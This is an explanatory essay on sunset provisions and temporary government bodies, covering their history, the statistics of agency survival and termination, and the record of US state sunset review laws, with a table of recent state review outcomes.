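# Sunset provisions and temporary bodies: how often they end on time, and whether AI-run organisations could be held to an end date

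## What a sunset provision is and how it is meant to work

A sunset provision is a clause that ends a law, a public body or a legal power on a stated date unless someone renews it. Legislatures have attached such clauses to army budgets, tax cuts, surveillance powers and the boards that license small professions. The practice is several centuries old, but the name dates from the 1970s, when American reformers argued that government agencies outlived their purpose because nobody had to decide whether to keep them. Most American states have since tried some version of sunset provisions.

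After a flood, a state legislature might set up a Flood Recovery Board to pay out repair grants, under an act that ends the board on 30 June 2031 unless a new act continues it. The board's mandate is the task and authority the legislature gave it, and the clause that sets the end date is the sunset provision. If the act also requires the state auditor to study the board in 2030 and advise on its future, that study, backed by the automatic end date, is a sunset review. If the legislature then votes to keep the board until 2035, that vote is a renewal.

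A typical sunset law has two parts, according to McMurtry (2002) in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for the United States Congress. One is a mechanism that forces legislators to act by threatening termination, and the other is a set of guidelines for evaluating what the body has done. A legislature can use either an end date or a review without the other. The Sedition Act of 1798 had only an end date, and it expired at the end of John Adams's presidency. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, do not regard it as a sunset provision in the modern sense, because nobody intended to renew it.

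Colorado's procedure has both parts. Pelegrin's *Sunset Review*, an explainer from the Colorado legislature's legal staff, describes how it applies to a licensing board. A new board gets a repeal date within ten years. About two years before that date, a state research office starts collecting data and meeting people with an interest in the board. It has to establish whether the public needs the board and whether the board's rules are the least restrictive that would serve the public interest. The office reports by 15 October of the year before the repeal. The legislature's lawyers draft a bill from the recommendations, a committee holds a public hearing on it, and the bill must then pass both chambers and go to the governor like any other. If the committee declines to introduce the bill, or it fails later, the repeal takes effect that summer and the board has one more year to finish its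 business.

### Who has to win the vote

Suppose the legislature that created the Flood Recovery Board has 100 members and needs 51 votes to pass a bill. Forty members want to keep the board, 35 want to close it, and the other 25 would rather spend the session on schools and will not vote for a bill either way. With these same opinions, whether the board survives depends on whether it has an end date. If it has none, the board stays, because the 35 members who want to close it cannot pass a bill to do so. With an end date, the board closes unless the legislature renews it, and the 40 members who want to keep it are 11 votes short.

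A sunset provision changes the default, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, distinguishes temporary from lasting laws in the same way. A temporary law ends unless the legislature acts, while a lasting law stays in force. Committees, a second chamber and a governor's veto all make a bill harder to pass. These obstacles normally protect a body from being closed, but once it has an end date they make it harder to renew. An end date should therefore raise a body's hazard rate, the chance that a body still in existence closes in a given year, at a time known in advance.

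In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that no generation has a right to bind the next, and that every constitution and every law therefore naturally expires after 19 years. He based this term on a mortality table, from which he calculated that half of all adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and rounded up. He wrote that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to automatic expiry, because the people cannot assemble themselves, factions get hold of the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A law that needs repealing therefore tends to survive whether or not a majority wants it.

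In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison accepted that obstacles to legislation weaken the power of repeal, but argued that the same obstacles would make it hard to renew laws that people depend on. Most property rights rest on statute, and they would lapse unless new acts passed in time. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and those who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. He preferred to treat silence as consent. But he accepted end dates in particular cases. Kysar notes that at the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Madison had argued that renewing a temporary law works better than repealing a lasting one where the policy question is hard.

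The choice between Jefferson's view and Madison's depends on whether it is worse to keep a law or body that should have ended or to lose one that should have stayed. Madison's view is plainly stronger for a code of property law, but Jefferson's may well be stronger for a grant-making board that has finished its task.

Legislators can gain from the reversed default even when they do not want to close anything, and Baugus and Bose favour this explanation for state sunset laws. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor runs it, and over time it drifts towards the governor's preferences. Cutting its budget is a clumsy remedy because the agency usually sits inside a larger department, and a threat to cut off the whole department's funding is hard to believe. Most state legislators are also part-time. An end date makes elimination the default, so a governor or an industry that wants the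 agency to continue has to bargain with the legislature. If this account is right, legislators are getting what they want from the mechanism when an agency is renewed with real changes, and a low closure rate is not enough to prove failure.

### Four outcomes and three questions

When the date arrives, the result can be an outright closure, in which the body and its functions both end, so that in the invented case nobody pays flood grants any more. In a closure with transfer, the body ends but its functions, staff or powers pass to another. Baugus and Bose give a small example from Maryland, where a 2002 review found that electrolysis, the removal of hair by electric current, still needed regulating but had too few licensees to support its own board. The state abolished its Board of Electrologists and set up an Electrology Practice Committee under the Board of Nursing. The old board would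 appear on a list of abolished boards, even though little would have changed for electrologists.

Renewal extends the body to a new end date, with or without changes to its work. Conversion to permanence removes the end date. Baugus and Bose also list four outcomes, but they count renewal with changes and renewal without changes separately and leave out conversion. Conversion deserves its own category because a body with no end date never comes up for review again, so it is missing from any later count of reviews and closures.

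Three questions separate a strong end date from a weak one. The first is who can renew the body. An official who can renew it with a signature has a far easier job than a legislature that must pass an act, and an official who also depends on the body's work has little reason to refuse.

Another question is what happens by default if the legislature does not act, and a law's title is a poor guide to the answer. In October 1978 the United States Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill, sponsored by Edmund Muskie of Maine, that would have put most federal programmes through review at least once every ten years and cut off those that Congress did not reauthorise. Some senators feared that a veto or a filibuster could then kill a programme with majority support, so Muskie added a way to vote such a programme one more year of funding. The House never voted on the bill. McMurtry recounts that when it came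 back in 1980, the Senate Rules Committee recommended a substitute that was still called a sunset bill, but no programme would have ended automatically under it. The substitute never reached the Senate floor.

A sunset law can also set out what happens to the money, the staff and the functions, as Colorado's does with its extra year. Where the law doesn't, the people deciding on renewal have to improvise a plan close to the deadline, and renewal is then the easiest course.

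### From continuance acts to Common Cause

The English Parliament was passing temporary laws by the sixteenth century, and had to keep passing further acts to stop them lapsing. Long before anyone had a theory of these practices, it was routinely renewing temporary laws, combining several in one act, and making some permanent. Parliament continued a 1543 statute on jurors in 1545 and made it perpetual in 1549, in an act that did the same for several unrelated laws. In 1678 it extended two statutes together for about seven years, one on lawsuits in which a party died between verdict and judgment, the other on the estates of people who died without a will. It made both perpetual in 1685. An act of 1696 dealt with several older laws together, including those on leather exports and the London coal trade. In 1796 a select committee of the House of Commons reviewed all the temporary laws, expired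 or expiring, and complained of irregularities in how Parliament had drafted the continuance acts.

The American constitution limits army appropriations to two years, a rule Alexander Hamilton defended in the *Federalist* because it would make Congress debate the matter again. The case for giving agencies end dates came later. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency should be abolished within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. McMurtry quotes Douglas as recalling that Roosevelt would roar with delight at the suggestion but did nothing about it.

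In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi turned the idea into a legislative proposal, a "tenure of statutes" act under which any law creating a federal agency would expire after five to ten years. He thought Congress gave agencies broad powers with hardly any instructions, leaving organised interests to bargain over the content. An expiring statute would oblige everyone involved to rewrite it more clearly, drawing on up to a decade of experience with it. Forty years later, in *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, he complained that Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, had given his idea a better name but lost most of its substance. "My purpose was not at all to reduce the government," he wrote.

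The name came from the Colorado chapter of Common Cause. Reformers there had already won "sunshine" laws on open government, and Kysar quotes the chapter's president: "My God, we've done sunshine, how about sunset?" Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. The same year John Gardner, the founding chairman of Common Cause, presented ten principles to a United States Senate subcommittee. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) reprints them.

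Under Gardner's principles, programmes and agencies end automatically on a fixed date unless a law recreates them. The date recurs, every six or eight years for example, so that re-evaluation becomes a habit. Legislatures phase the system in, starting where it fits best, and review everything in one policy area together, which makes it easier to merge and prune. Before any committee considers a renewal, existing evaluation units, strengthened for the task, carry out competent preliminary studies using general criteria set by law. Gardner also wanted committees reorganised, mainly in Congress, with rotating members. He asked for public hearings, public access to information, and safeguards against arbitrary termination, including provision for outstanding obligations and displaced staff.

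Only two of the ten concern the end date itself, and most of the others concern the quality of the review. Six years later, Stephens called the number of agencies closed "the wrong yardstick of success". Neither Lowi nor Common Cause had made shrinking government the main goal of sunset laws.

### Why it might work, and why it might not

The main argument for an end date is that it sets a date for reviewing the law. Stephens observes that legislators would rather make new laws than make existing ones work, and without a deadline they are not normally obliged to go back. An end date also lets them decide with better information than they had at the start. Kysar doubts this last point, since Congress can amend a lasting law whenever it learns something new, and gives the example of a ban on HIV-positive travellers that Congress wrote into law in 1993 and lifted in 2008. But that took fifteen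 years, and a ten-year end date would have put the question to Congress in 2003.

Her stronger objection is that a body's beneficiaries organise before each deadline while the public mostly stays away. The beneficiaries would lose a lot if the body ended, but its cost is spread across everyone else. Lobbyists earn fees each time, and members of Congress collect support from the groups that need their votes, so both have a reason to want repeated deadlines that never end the body. Douglas hoped that a time limit would prevent capture, but if this argument is right, repeated renewals could deepen it. Baugus and Bose likewise expected to find that state sunset laws existed mainly to extract political favours, but came to doubt it. They found the circumstantial evidence weak or absent in many states, though they had only indirect measures, such as how partisan the reviewing committees were.

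The timing of costs also works against closure. Say the Flood Recovery Board costs $4 million a year to run, and closing it would cost $6 million once, for severance, the lease and the handover of unfinished cases. In any single year, renewing the board is cheaper than closing it. After ten renewals, the state has spent $40 million and still has to pay the $6 million to close it. Gardner's provision for obligations and staff can be read as an attempt to deal with this by settling the closing costs before they become an argument for renewal.

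Bundling renewals also weakens sunset provisions. Congress renews a set of temporary tax breaks, known as extenders, almost entirely as a group, often retroactively after they have lapsed. Of 21 that were due to expire in 2008, five did. A member who objects to one has to vote against them all, so Congress never decides on each one separately, as the end dates were meant to make it do.

Some end dates are set to lower a law's estimated cost rather than to force a later decision. When Congress's budget committees estimate the cost of a temporary tax cut, they assume that it will expire, which makes it look cheaper than a permanent one. In 2003 centrist legislators insisted on a limit of $350 billion, and Republicans fitted deeper cuts under it by giving most of them end dates. Kysar concludes that legislatures should presume against temporary laws. This presumption should be strongest when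 the date is set for budgetary reasons and weakest in emergencies and experiments, where a sensible date is easier to choose and the interested groups may disband once the crisis is over. Kysar concedes that these groups may instead stay and lobby for the benefits to continue.

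## How long government agencies live, with and without an end date

Agencies with no legal end date also close, so the closure of a temporary body does not by itself show that its end date worked. Judging the effect of an end date requires knowing how often agencies without one close, and at what age.

The best measure of how long agencies live is the hazard rate, the share of surviving agencies that close in a given year. Suppose a state has 200 boards and 10 of them close in one year. The hazard rate that year is 5%. If 19 of the remaining 190 close the next year, it rises to 10%. Researchers can calculate these rates even if most of the boards are still open when the count stops, because each board is counted only in the years when it could have closed. To calculate a simple average of lifetimes, they would have to leave out the open boards or guess when they will close.

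### The agencies of 1923

In 1967 the economist Anthony Downs wrote that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die, and Lowi came to agree with him. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tried to check this kind of claim in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the organisations inside the federal executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Of the 175 on the earlier list, 148 had survived and 27 had died, which is 15% over half a century, or about 0.3% a year.

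Later writers have divided the 27 deaths by different totals. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, uses 421 agencies, which would lower the share to 6%. But the 421 appears to cover every agency on either list, including 246 that did not yet exist in 1923. Those 246 were included because they were alive in 1973, so they could not have died before then. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, give Kaufman's result as 15%, which fits the total without those 246.

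Even 15% is too low as a general estimate, because an agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973 appears on neither of Kaufman's lists. Boin and colleagues identified 63 federal bodies that started during the New Deal, between 1933 and 1936 in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, and 54% of them lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman's count leaves out all of those closures. He also looked only at executive departments, where Lewis thinks agencies may be safer than independent ones, and many of the organisations he studied carried out functions as old as the federal government. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

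### Agencies created since 1946

Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of the federal government, which has an appendix of bodies that have ended since 1933. He included every agency created between 1946 and 1997, except advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies and offices too small for the *Manual* to list. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997.

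He prints this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's digest of his article. The slip doesn't affect his argument. His agencies existed for a total of 6,550 agency-years, so their average hazard rate was about 3.8% a year, more than ten times the rate in Kaufman's sample.

Lewis's main explanation is that opponents who fail to stop a new agency try again when they gain power. For each year of each agency's life, he recorded whether the president and the majority in the House of Representatives came from a different party than when the agency began. He used a Cox model, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard rate without assuming how that rate changes with age.

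A president from the other party raised an agency's risk of closure by about two-thirds. The risk was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided, because the agency's defenders had no branch of government from which to block a closure. A new House majority alone made little difference. The agencies most at risk were created when one party controlled the whole government and later faced a government wholly controlled by the other. Lewis estimates that they were about 20% less likely to survive ten years and 25% less likely to survive thirty.

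How an agency was created also mattered. Agencies that Congress created by statute had about half the hazard of termination of those the executive set up itself. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, used the same data to split the executive group further. Compared with agencies created by presidential order, the hazard was about a third as high for statutory agencies and about two-thirds as high for agencies that a department created by its own order. A president can revoke an order alone, but closing a statutory agency normally requires getting a bill through Congress.

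Boin and colleagues did not find this advantage in their New Deal bodies after allowing for other features. In their data, 83% of the bodies that closed did so while the Democrats, who had founded them, held both the presidency and Congress, compared with 45% in Lewis's data. So a change of party can't explain most of the New Deal closures. Many of these were emergency bodies, and the emergency ended while Roosevelt's party was still in power.

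### Why the risk peaks early

Downs thought that agencies gradually win over clients and members of Congress, which implies that their risk of termination should be highest at the start and fall from then on. Another older theory holds that the coalition that founds an agency is strongest on the first day and slowly breaks up, so the risk should rise with age. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the risk rises and then falls.

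In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how good it will be. She learns about it from two kinds of rare event: failures, where the agency bungles something both sides wanted done, and defections, where it does something the politicians overseeing it did not want. Both happen at random but at a steady average rate that differs between agencies. She knows the rate for agencies in general but can learn this agency's rate only by waiting. She sees little between these events because newspapers rarely report that an agency is doing well.

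Let Z(t) be the total harm the agency has done her by age t, and λ the harm an average agency does in a year. She closes the agency when

Z(t) − λt > C + W

where C is the cost of closing it and W is the value of waiting for more information. W is positive because closure is hard to reverse. If she closes a sound agency after a run of bad luck, she can't easily get it back, so she holds off even when the excess harm has already passed the cost of closing.

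Suppose the Flood Recovery Board, the invented board from the previous section, has no end date. An average agency does 2 points of harm a year, and the threshold C + W is 10 points. In its first year the board has a scandal that does 7 points of harm. That is 5 more than average, so the board survives. In its third year a second scandal does 10 points of harm, which brings the board's total to 17, against 6 for an average agency. The excess of 11 is over the threshold, so the legislature closes the board. If the second scandal had come in the sixth year, an average agency would have done 12 points of harm by then, the excess would have been only 5, and the board would have survived.

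This explains why the hazard rises and then falls. Almost no agency closes at once, because evidence takes time to build up. The hazard peaks after a few years, when the bad agencies have passed the threshold. It then falls because the agencies that remain are mostly good or lucky. Some never reach the threshold.

Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on Lewis's data, after removing the temporary agencies and a few others that did not belong. Of the 398 agencies left, 227 (57%) had ended. The raw hazard rate peaked at about five years. When they estimated the risk separately for each year of age, the odds of closure in the fifth year were about twice those in the first and more than twice those in the tenth. However, the risk was as high in the second year as in the fifth, and in other versions of the model the peak fell anywhere between five and twelve years. They give the most dangerous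 age as five in their abstract but twelve in their conclusion.

The evidence that the risk of termination falls after its peak is stronger than the evidence that it rises beforehand. In the year-by-year estimates, the difference between the first year and the fifth is significant only at the 10% level. The pattern could also have other causes. New agencies might be safe only because their opponents have not had time to win an election, but the pattern remained when Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party. Agencies might also become more expensive to run over their first few years, which Carpenter and Lewis had no data to test.

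They did find some support for the idea that the cost of closing an agency deters politicians. Agencies were less likely to be closed in deficit years, even though most politicians who propose closing an agency say it will save money, which suggests that closures should be most common when the deficit is large. Severance pay, relocation and concessions to the agency's supporters all cost money at the start, when a government in deficit can least afford them. As noted earlier, such costs might also lead a legislature to keep renewing a board that would be cheaper to close in the long run. The result is not very robust, though. In one version of their model, the effect of the budget shrank and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the number of new agencies in each year.

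If the model is right, the age at which an agency reaches its end date matters a good deal. A date after one or two years forces a decision before there is much evidence to judge the agency by. A date after fifteen or twenty years mostly applies to agencies that politicians have stopped thinking about closing, where a compulsory decision could make the most difference. Carpenter and Lewis could not test this because they excluded temporary agencies.

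### What counts as a death

All of these figures depend on what counts as the death of an agency. Lewis started from the appendix in the *Manual* and removed agencies that had only changed their name or moved intact into a larger body. He counted an agency as dead if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, even if the staff and some of the work carried on.

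His 251 deaths therefore include outright closures and closures with transfer, and he does not say how many of each. He thinks that transfer is the usual outcome. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions, and Boin and colleagues report that more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs. The National Biological Service also lost its independence, but most of its people and work went to the Geological Survey. The Interstate Commerce Commission closed the same year, and Congress created the Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining duties. Carpenter and Lewis conclude that the federal government often ends agencies but rarely gives up their commitments. The 59% is best read as an upper limit on outright closures, and the true share may be far lower.

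The rule for deciding when a new agency begins causes similar problems. Lewis counted the National Archives and Records Service of 1949 as new because it had a new name and extra duties, though it kept much of the character of the National Archives Establishment. He did not count the Social Security Administration as new when it became independent in 1994, because it kept its name.

Boin and colleagues used a broader rule, under which any merger or split ends the organisations involved. The merger of four agencies into the government's drug enforcement agency would count as four deaths, even though the government continued to enforce drug laws. An agency can also lose most of its purpose before it legally ends. Carpenter and Lewis say this arguably happened to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines until 1985. They date deaths from the legal end, arguing that such cases are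 rare and usually lead to formal closure anyway.

The problem is worse in Britain, where many agencies are units inside a ministry with their own chief executive and targets. Oliver James and colleagues studied these executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 in *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016) and found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created. An agency's performance against its targets had no detectable effect on whether it was ended. But an executive agency can end with little change for the public. When Jobcentre Plus, which ran the country's job centres, lost its agency status in 2011, the centres carried on under the ministry.

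Sanneke Kuipers, one of Boin's co-authors, and other colleagues have since argued that researchers disagree about what termination means and that the definition they choose affects their findings about survival. Some researchers now count "transitions" instead, which include cases where an organisation is gone, absorbed or replaced by a successor. This measure is more consistent, but it is even less useful for telling whether the work stopped.

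Lewis defends counting transfers as terminations because an agency's place in government determines how many political appointees it has and how close it is to the White House. These affect the policies it carries out, so a transfer can matter a great deal to the people who wanted it. An end date sets a stricter test, because a legislature that writes one into a law usually means that the task should finish, and a transferred task continues.

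### Agencies meant to be temporary

Lewis also recorded which agencies were designed to be temporary, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold the assets of failed savings institutions. Their coefficient is 1.30, the largest in his main model. Because Cox coefficients are logarithms, temporary status multiplied the hazard by e^1.30, or about 3.7, with the other factors held equal.

To turn this into lifetimes, suppose that a share S of ordinary agencies survives to a given age. If the hazard is 3.67 times as high at every age before that, the share of temporary agencies that survives is S to the power 3.67. Carpenter and Lewis give 12 years as the median survival time of their ordinary agencies. If half of them survive that long, the share of temporary agencies still alive at 12 years is

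0.5^3.67 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. The 12 years may be too short, because the median seems to count agencies that were still alive in 1997 as if they had ended then. But the 8% does not depend on it. Whatever the age at which half of the ordinary agencies have gone, the same formula gives 8% for the temporary ones. At the earlier age when 90% of ordinary agencies are still alive, it gives 68%.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Lewis ran his model with and without the temporary agencies, and the two runs differ by 20 agencies, 18 of which had ended. These 20 closed at a rate of about 10.5% a year, against 3.7% for the rest. With so few cases, the true closure rate for temporary agencies could plausibly be between about 1.9 and 7 times that of the others, which would put the share surviving at 12 years anywhere from 26% to below 1%.

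The bigger difficulty is that these agencies had finite tasks as well as short expected lives. A body that exists to sell a fixed stock of assets runs out of work when it has sold them, whether or not its statute sets an end date. Legislators are also more likely to call a body temporary when they already expect it to close. Lewis's figure shows that temporary agencies end sooner, but it can't show how much of the difference is due to an end date.

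The New Deal bodies allow a rough comparison of agencies with and without an end date. Boin and colleagues counted a body as having a sunset clause if the *Manual* listed an official cut-off date or a fixed budget for it when it began. The 11 of 63 bodies with a clause lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 years for the rest. With controls for other features of the bodies and the politics of the time, a clause raised the hazard of a body ending by about 80%, but this was not statistically significant.

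They see no apparent link between an end date and a body's lifespan. That describes the data fairly, but eleven bodies are too few to rule out a large effect. The margin of error runs from a hazard a fifth lower than normal to one four times normal, so it includes both no effect and Lewis's figure of 3.7. The average lifespan is more informative. These bodies had a cut-off date or a fixed budget, yet they lasted more than two decades on average. Even if a few very old survivors raised that average, it should not have been so high if the limits had usually held.

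The eight relief organisations, which Roosevelt's government set up to deal with poverty and unemployment, lasted 8.1 years on average, compared with 31.3 for the other bodies. At first they were less likely to be closed than the others, but after about five years they were much more likely to be. Boin and colleagues think this happened because the problems they were set up to solve had faded, and say that sunset clauses had little if anything to do with it. In this small group, at least, running out of work seems to have predicted closure better than having an end date did.

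Boin and colleagues suggest several reasons a body might outlive its end date. Its leaders may persuade their patrons that they still need it. Its staff, knowing when it is due to close, may work harder or find it a new purpose. Its founders may have included the sunset clause only to reassure critics while the law was passing. The clause might even protect the body, since opponents have little reason to attack something that is due to end, and may not be ready to fight when its supporters ask for more time. These are conjectures, and eleven cases are too few to show which are correct.

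## Sunset review laws in the American states since 1976

The states provide a much larger sample than the New Deal bodies because their sunset laws set end dates for whole groups of agencies at once. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and McMurtry counts 36 states with some version of one by 1982. In every case, the legislature decided whether to renew an agency.

Ten of the early laws covered only regulatory agencies, mostly the boards that license trades and professions. Fifteen covered regulators and a selection of other bodies, and ten covered every agency the legislature had created. Review cycles ranged from four years in Alabama to twelve in Texas. According to Stephens, most states began with the regulators, as Common Cause had advised, because they were small enough for legislators to learn on, attracted a lot of complaints and were hardly touched by the ordinary budget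 process. Some were funded entirely by licence fees, so closing them would save the state budget nothing. That limited from the start how much sunset laws could be expected to shrink government.

### How Florida stopped regulating trucks

Florida's review of trucking in 1979 and 1980 shows each stage of the process, and it is one of the few cases in which automatic expiry had a large effect. Florida's 1976 sunset law scheduled 94 regulatory laws to lapse in groups between 1978 and 1982, starting with those on professional boards. The 1980 group included the law under which the state's Public Service Commission had regulated trucking since 1929. A firm entering the business had to pay a $500 filing fee and prove that the public needed its service. Established carriers set their prices jointly and submitted them to the commission for approval.

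The evaluation began in the summer of 1979. A House committee commissioned a background study from Florida State University, and committees in both chambers worked from an audit of the commission's trucking programme. The committees collected reports from federal agencies, trucking associations and outside experts, then held public hearings. The sunset law required them to consider whether the regulation was necessary and whether it worked. The House committee put the burden of proof on supporters of the regulation and decided they had not shown that the public would suffer without it.

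The Florida Trucking Association, the business federation Associated Industries of Florida and many individual companies lobbied hard to save the law. The Senate passed a bill in April 1980, and the House passed a different one in May. The Senate appointed members to a conference committee to agree on one text, but the House did not, so neither bill became law and the old law lapsed on 1 July 1980. The legislature dealt with truck safety separately and gave enforcement to the state's transport department.

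If the 1929 law had had no end date, the same deadlock would have left it in force. Like the 40 members who wanted to keep the Flood Recovery Board in the invented example, the truckers needed to pass a bill, while their opponents only needed to block one. The end date was not the only cause, though. Most of the people Stephens's team interviewed credited legislative leaders who held out against the industry. When the Florida Chamber of Commerce surveyed truckers and local communities about nine months later, 10% or fewer thought the change had done harm.

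### What the Common Cause survey counted

In April 1981 Common Cause sent a questionnaire to the officials who ran sunset reviews in the 35 states that then had a law, and all 35 returned it. The survey's counts of agencies deserve more trust than the opinions it collected, because Common Cause had campaigned for these laws since 1976 and the respondents were describing their own work. Many questions also asked them what legislators thought, and a few replied that Common Cause should ask the legislators.

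The states reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies between 1976 and 1981, with the annual number rising from 15 to about 500. Of the 1,129 agencies whose outcome survey respondents reported, legislatures terminated 18%, modified 38% and recreated 44% with little or no change. If none of the others closed, the terminated share falls to about 14%. Arkansas skews the split between modification and simple renewal, because it reviewed 136 agencies in 1979 and 89 in 1981 and renewed very large numbers of them unchanged. Without those two rounds, the figures are 21% terminated, 44% modified and 35% recreated largely or wholly unchanged.

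Even the lower figure for terminations overstates what the end dates did, because some of these agencies had already stopped working. Removing them from the statute book was useful, but it didn't end any work. In 1980 Mississippi's legislature scheduled 16 agencies for review and found that only one still functioned, which it renewed with changes. Mergers and executive orders had eliminated some of the others, and some had become inactive. Stephens does not say how Mississippi reported these fifteen. If it reported them as terminations, they make up about 7% of all the terminations in the survey.

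Other terminations transferred an agency's functions to another body or were later reversed. West Virginia terminated four of the six agencies it reviewed in 1981 and gave the functions of two of them to other state agencies. Oregon abolished its board of plumber examiners and gave its duties to a new board. Arizona's governor re-established one of three agencies that had just ended, and South Dakota reinstated one of the three licensing boards it had terminated. Stephens does not count these cases separately, so the share of outright closures is unknown, as it is for the federal agencies in Lewis's data.

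The distinction between modifying an agency and renewing it unchanged is also imprecise. Stephens writes that Florida re-enacted none of the 62 regulatory laws it reviewed from 1978 to 1980 without some change, but her summary of the state's 1980 round lists nine of 25 as recreated unchanged. She acknowledges that the distinction is somewhat arbitrary, since some states counted an agency as recreated even when they had made minor changes to it.

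The attention each agency got varied even more. Alabama's law let legislators vote only yes or no, over four years, on about 100 named agencies and every other "unit of government". Nobody was sure when the unnamed ones were due for a vote. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, less than a minute each, and it did much the same the next year. Observers called it the "High Noon" law. In 1979 the legislature allowed its sunset committee to recommend changing an agency as well as keeping or abolishing it.

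Tennessee took the opposite approach. Its auditors used a short preliminary survey to decide which agencies were worth a longer review, then allocated 6,000 hours to the department of mental health and fewer than 50 to four agricultural boards combined. Across the states that kept figures, the median review took about 500 staff hours and cost $10,000. States that spent more staff time on each review terminated a larger share of agencies. This is only a correlation among a few dozen states, and legislatures that wanted to close agencies may have been more willing to pay for staff. But it fits the experience of Alabama, where legislators could not have known much about most of the agencies they were voting on.

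### Who came to the hearings

Almost every state held public hearings on every agency it reviewed, but in 70% of states the average audience was 25 people or fewer. Respondents ranked representatives of the regulated industries as the largest group, followed by licence holders, then the press, with consumer groups some way behind. A third of respondents said the only public response came from licensed professionals who wanted their regulation to continue. Florida's legislative leaders tried to correct the imbalance by hiring two people to speak for the public at committee meetings. Both resigned after the 1979 round, and the legislature did not replace them.

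Stephens estimates that legislators accepted 69% of the evaluators' recommendations on average. Where they refused, respondents in five states out of eight blamed pressure from professional associations to preserve an agency. About one in four said that legislators simply disagreed, and one in six cited pressure from other constituents. These are the evaluators' own explanations, and they may be quick to blame lobbyists when their advice is rejected. States where licence holders turned out in larger numbers also made fewer of the reforms that increase competition, such as allowing members of a profession to advertise, and this finding depends less on the evaluators' opinions.

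The survey gives good support to Kysar's worry that beneficiaries organise before each deadline while the public stays away. The deadlines still had effects short of closure. A third of respondents had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before a review, and almost half the states had begun to require members of the public on boards and commissions. In 1979 the *Miami Herald* reported that Florida's medical board was failing to discipline irresponsible doctors. A scheduled sunset review confirmed this and gave the legislature an occasion, which it used, to tighten the disciplinary procedures.

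### Repeals and quieter retreats

Professions could avoid repeated renewal fights by getting the deadline itself repealed. In 1981 North Carolina's sunset commission was due to report on the boards that oversee the state's lawyers and doctors, and both groups disliked its recommendations. The legislature took away the commission's staff and repealed automatic termination, leaving legislative committees to review certain boards with no penalty for inaction. Legislators had also complained that the commission cost too much and took too long. Colorado and Maryland faced similar complaints and lobbying, but both kept their laws. Colorado's senators rejected a repeal bill by 20 votes to 11, and the state lengthened its review cycle from six years to ten.

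By 1990, 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset review had stopped using it. McMurtry quotes a survey published that year in which Richard Kearney attributed this to the time and money reviews took, lobbying by vested interests, disappointment that so few agencies closed, and low public participation. Mississippi's law ended in December 1984 and South Carolina repealed its own in 1998. Florida, which had produced the most striking closure, abandoned its process in 2011.

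It is hard to say how many states still have a sunset law. McMurtry found 18 active laws in 2002, and the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011) gives 24, based on a 2009 survey. Some of the difference comes from definitions. McMurtry even lists Mississippi among the states that never had a sunset law.

The notes to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, a table in its *Book of the States* based on a 2023 survey, show that the counts differ because many states kept the reviews but gave up automatic termination. Georgia eliminated its six-year automatic termination cycle in 1992, and its legislature must now pass a bill to close an agency. Kansas ended its law the same year but continues to audit and evaluate selected agencies. Wyoming's programme evaluations grew out of its sunset process, but the state no longer schedules any agency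 to end. Nevada created a sunset subcommittee in 2011 to review every board at least once in ten years. Its recommendations go to a legislative commission, which may reject them or ask for a bill, so a board survives if nobody acts. Vermont set up an advisory commission to recommend which boards should end, and gave that commission a time limit.

Washington State still has the full mechanism. The *Guide to sunset reviews*, from the legislature's audit committee (JLARC), explains how it works. A new programme runs for at least seven years before its end date. Within a year of the law taking effect, the agency must give the auditors its performance measures and a plan for collecting the data. The auditors finish their review a year before the end date and must recommend what the legislature should do. If the legislature does nothing, the programme ends, and a separate clause repeals the laws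 behind it the following year. Requiring the measures and data plan at the start addresses a complaint from nearly half of the 1981 respondents, who lacked adequate measurements of agency performance.

### How often boards close now

The best recent figures come from Baugus and Bose, who collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, most of them between 2005 and 2014. The states eliminated 104 boards or laws, or 21%, slightly more than in the Common Cause survey. But 79 of the 104 were in Ohio, which reviews far more small boards and ad hoc committees than other states do. Without Ohio, the share is 11%. Texas, which has the most active commission, eliminated 14. The other nine states eliminated 11 of the 152 they reviewed, about 7%.

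| State | Years | Reviews | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 |
| Maryland | 2007–2012 | 47 | 3 |
| Nevada | 2012 | 29 | 3 |
| Oklahoma | 2012 | 21 | 2 |
| Alaska | 2012–2014 | 17 | 0 |
| Connecticut | 2013–2014 | 12 | 0 |
| Delaware | 2014 | 10 | 0 |
| Arizona | 2007–2013 | 9 | 0 |
| Washington | 2007–2014 | 6 | 2 |
| Hawaii | 2010–2014 | 1 | 1 |

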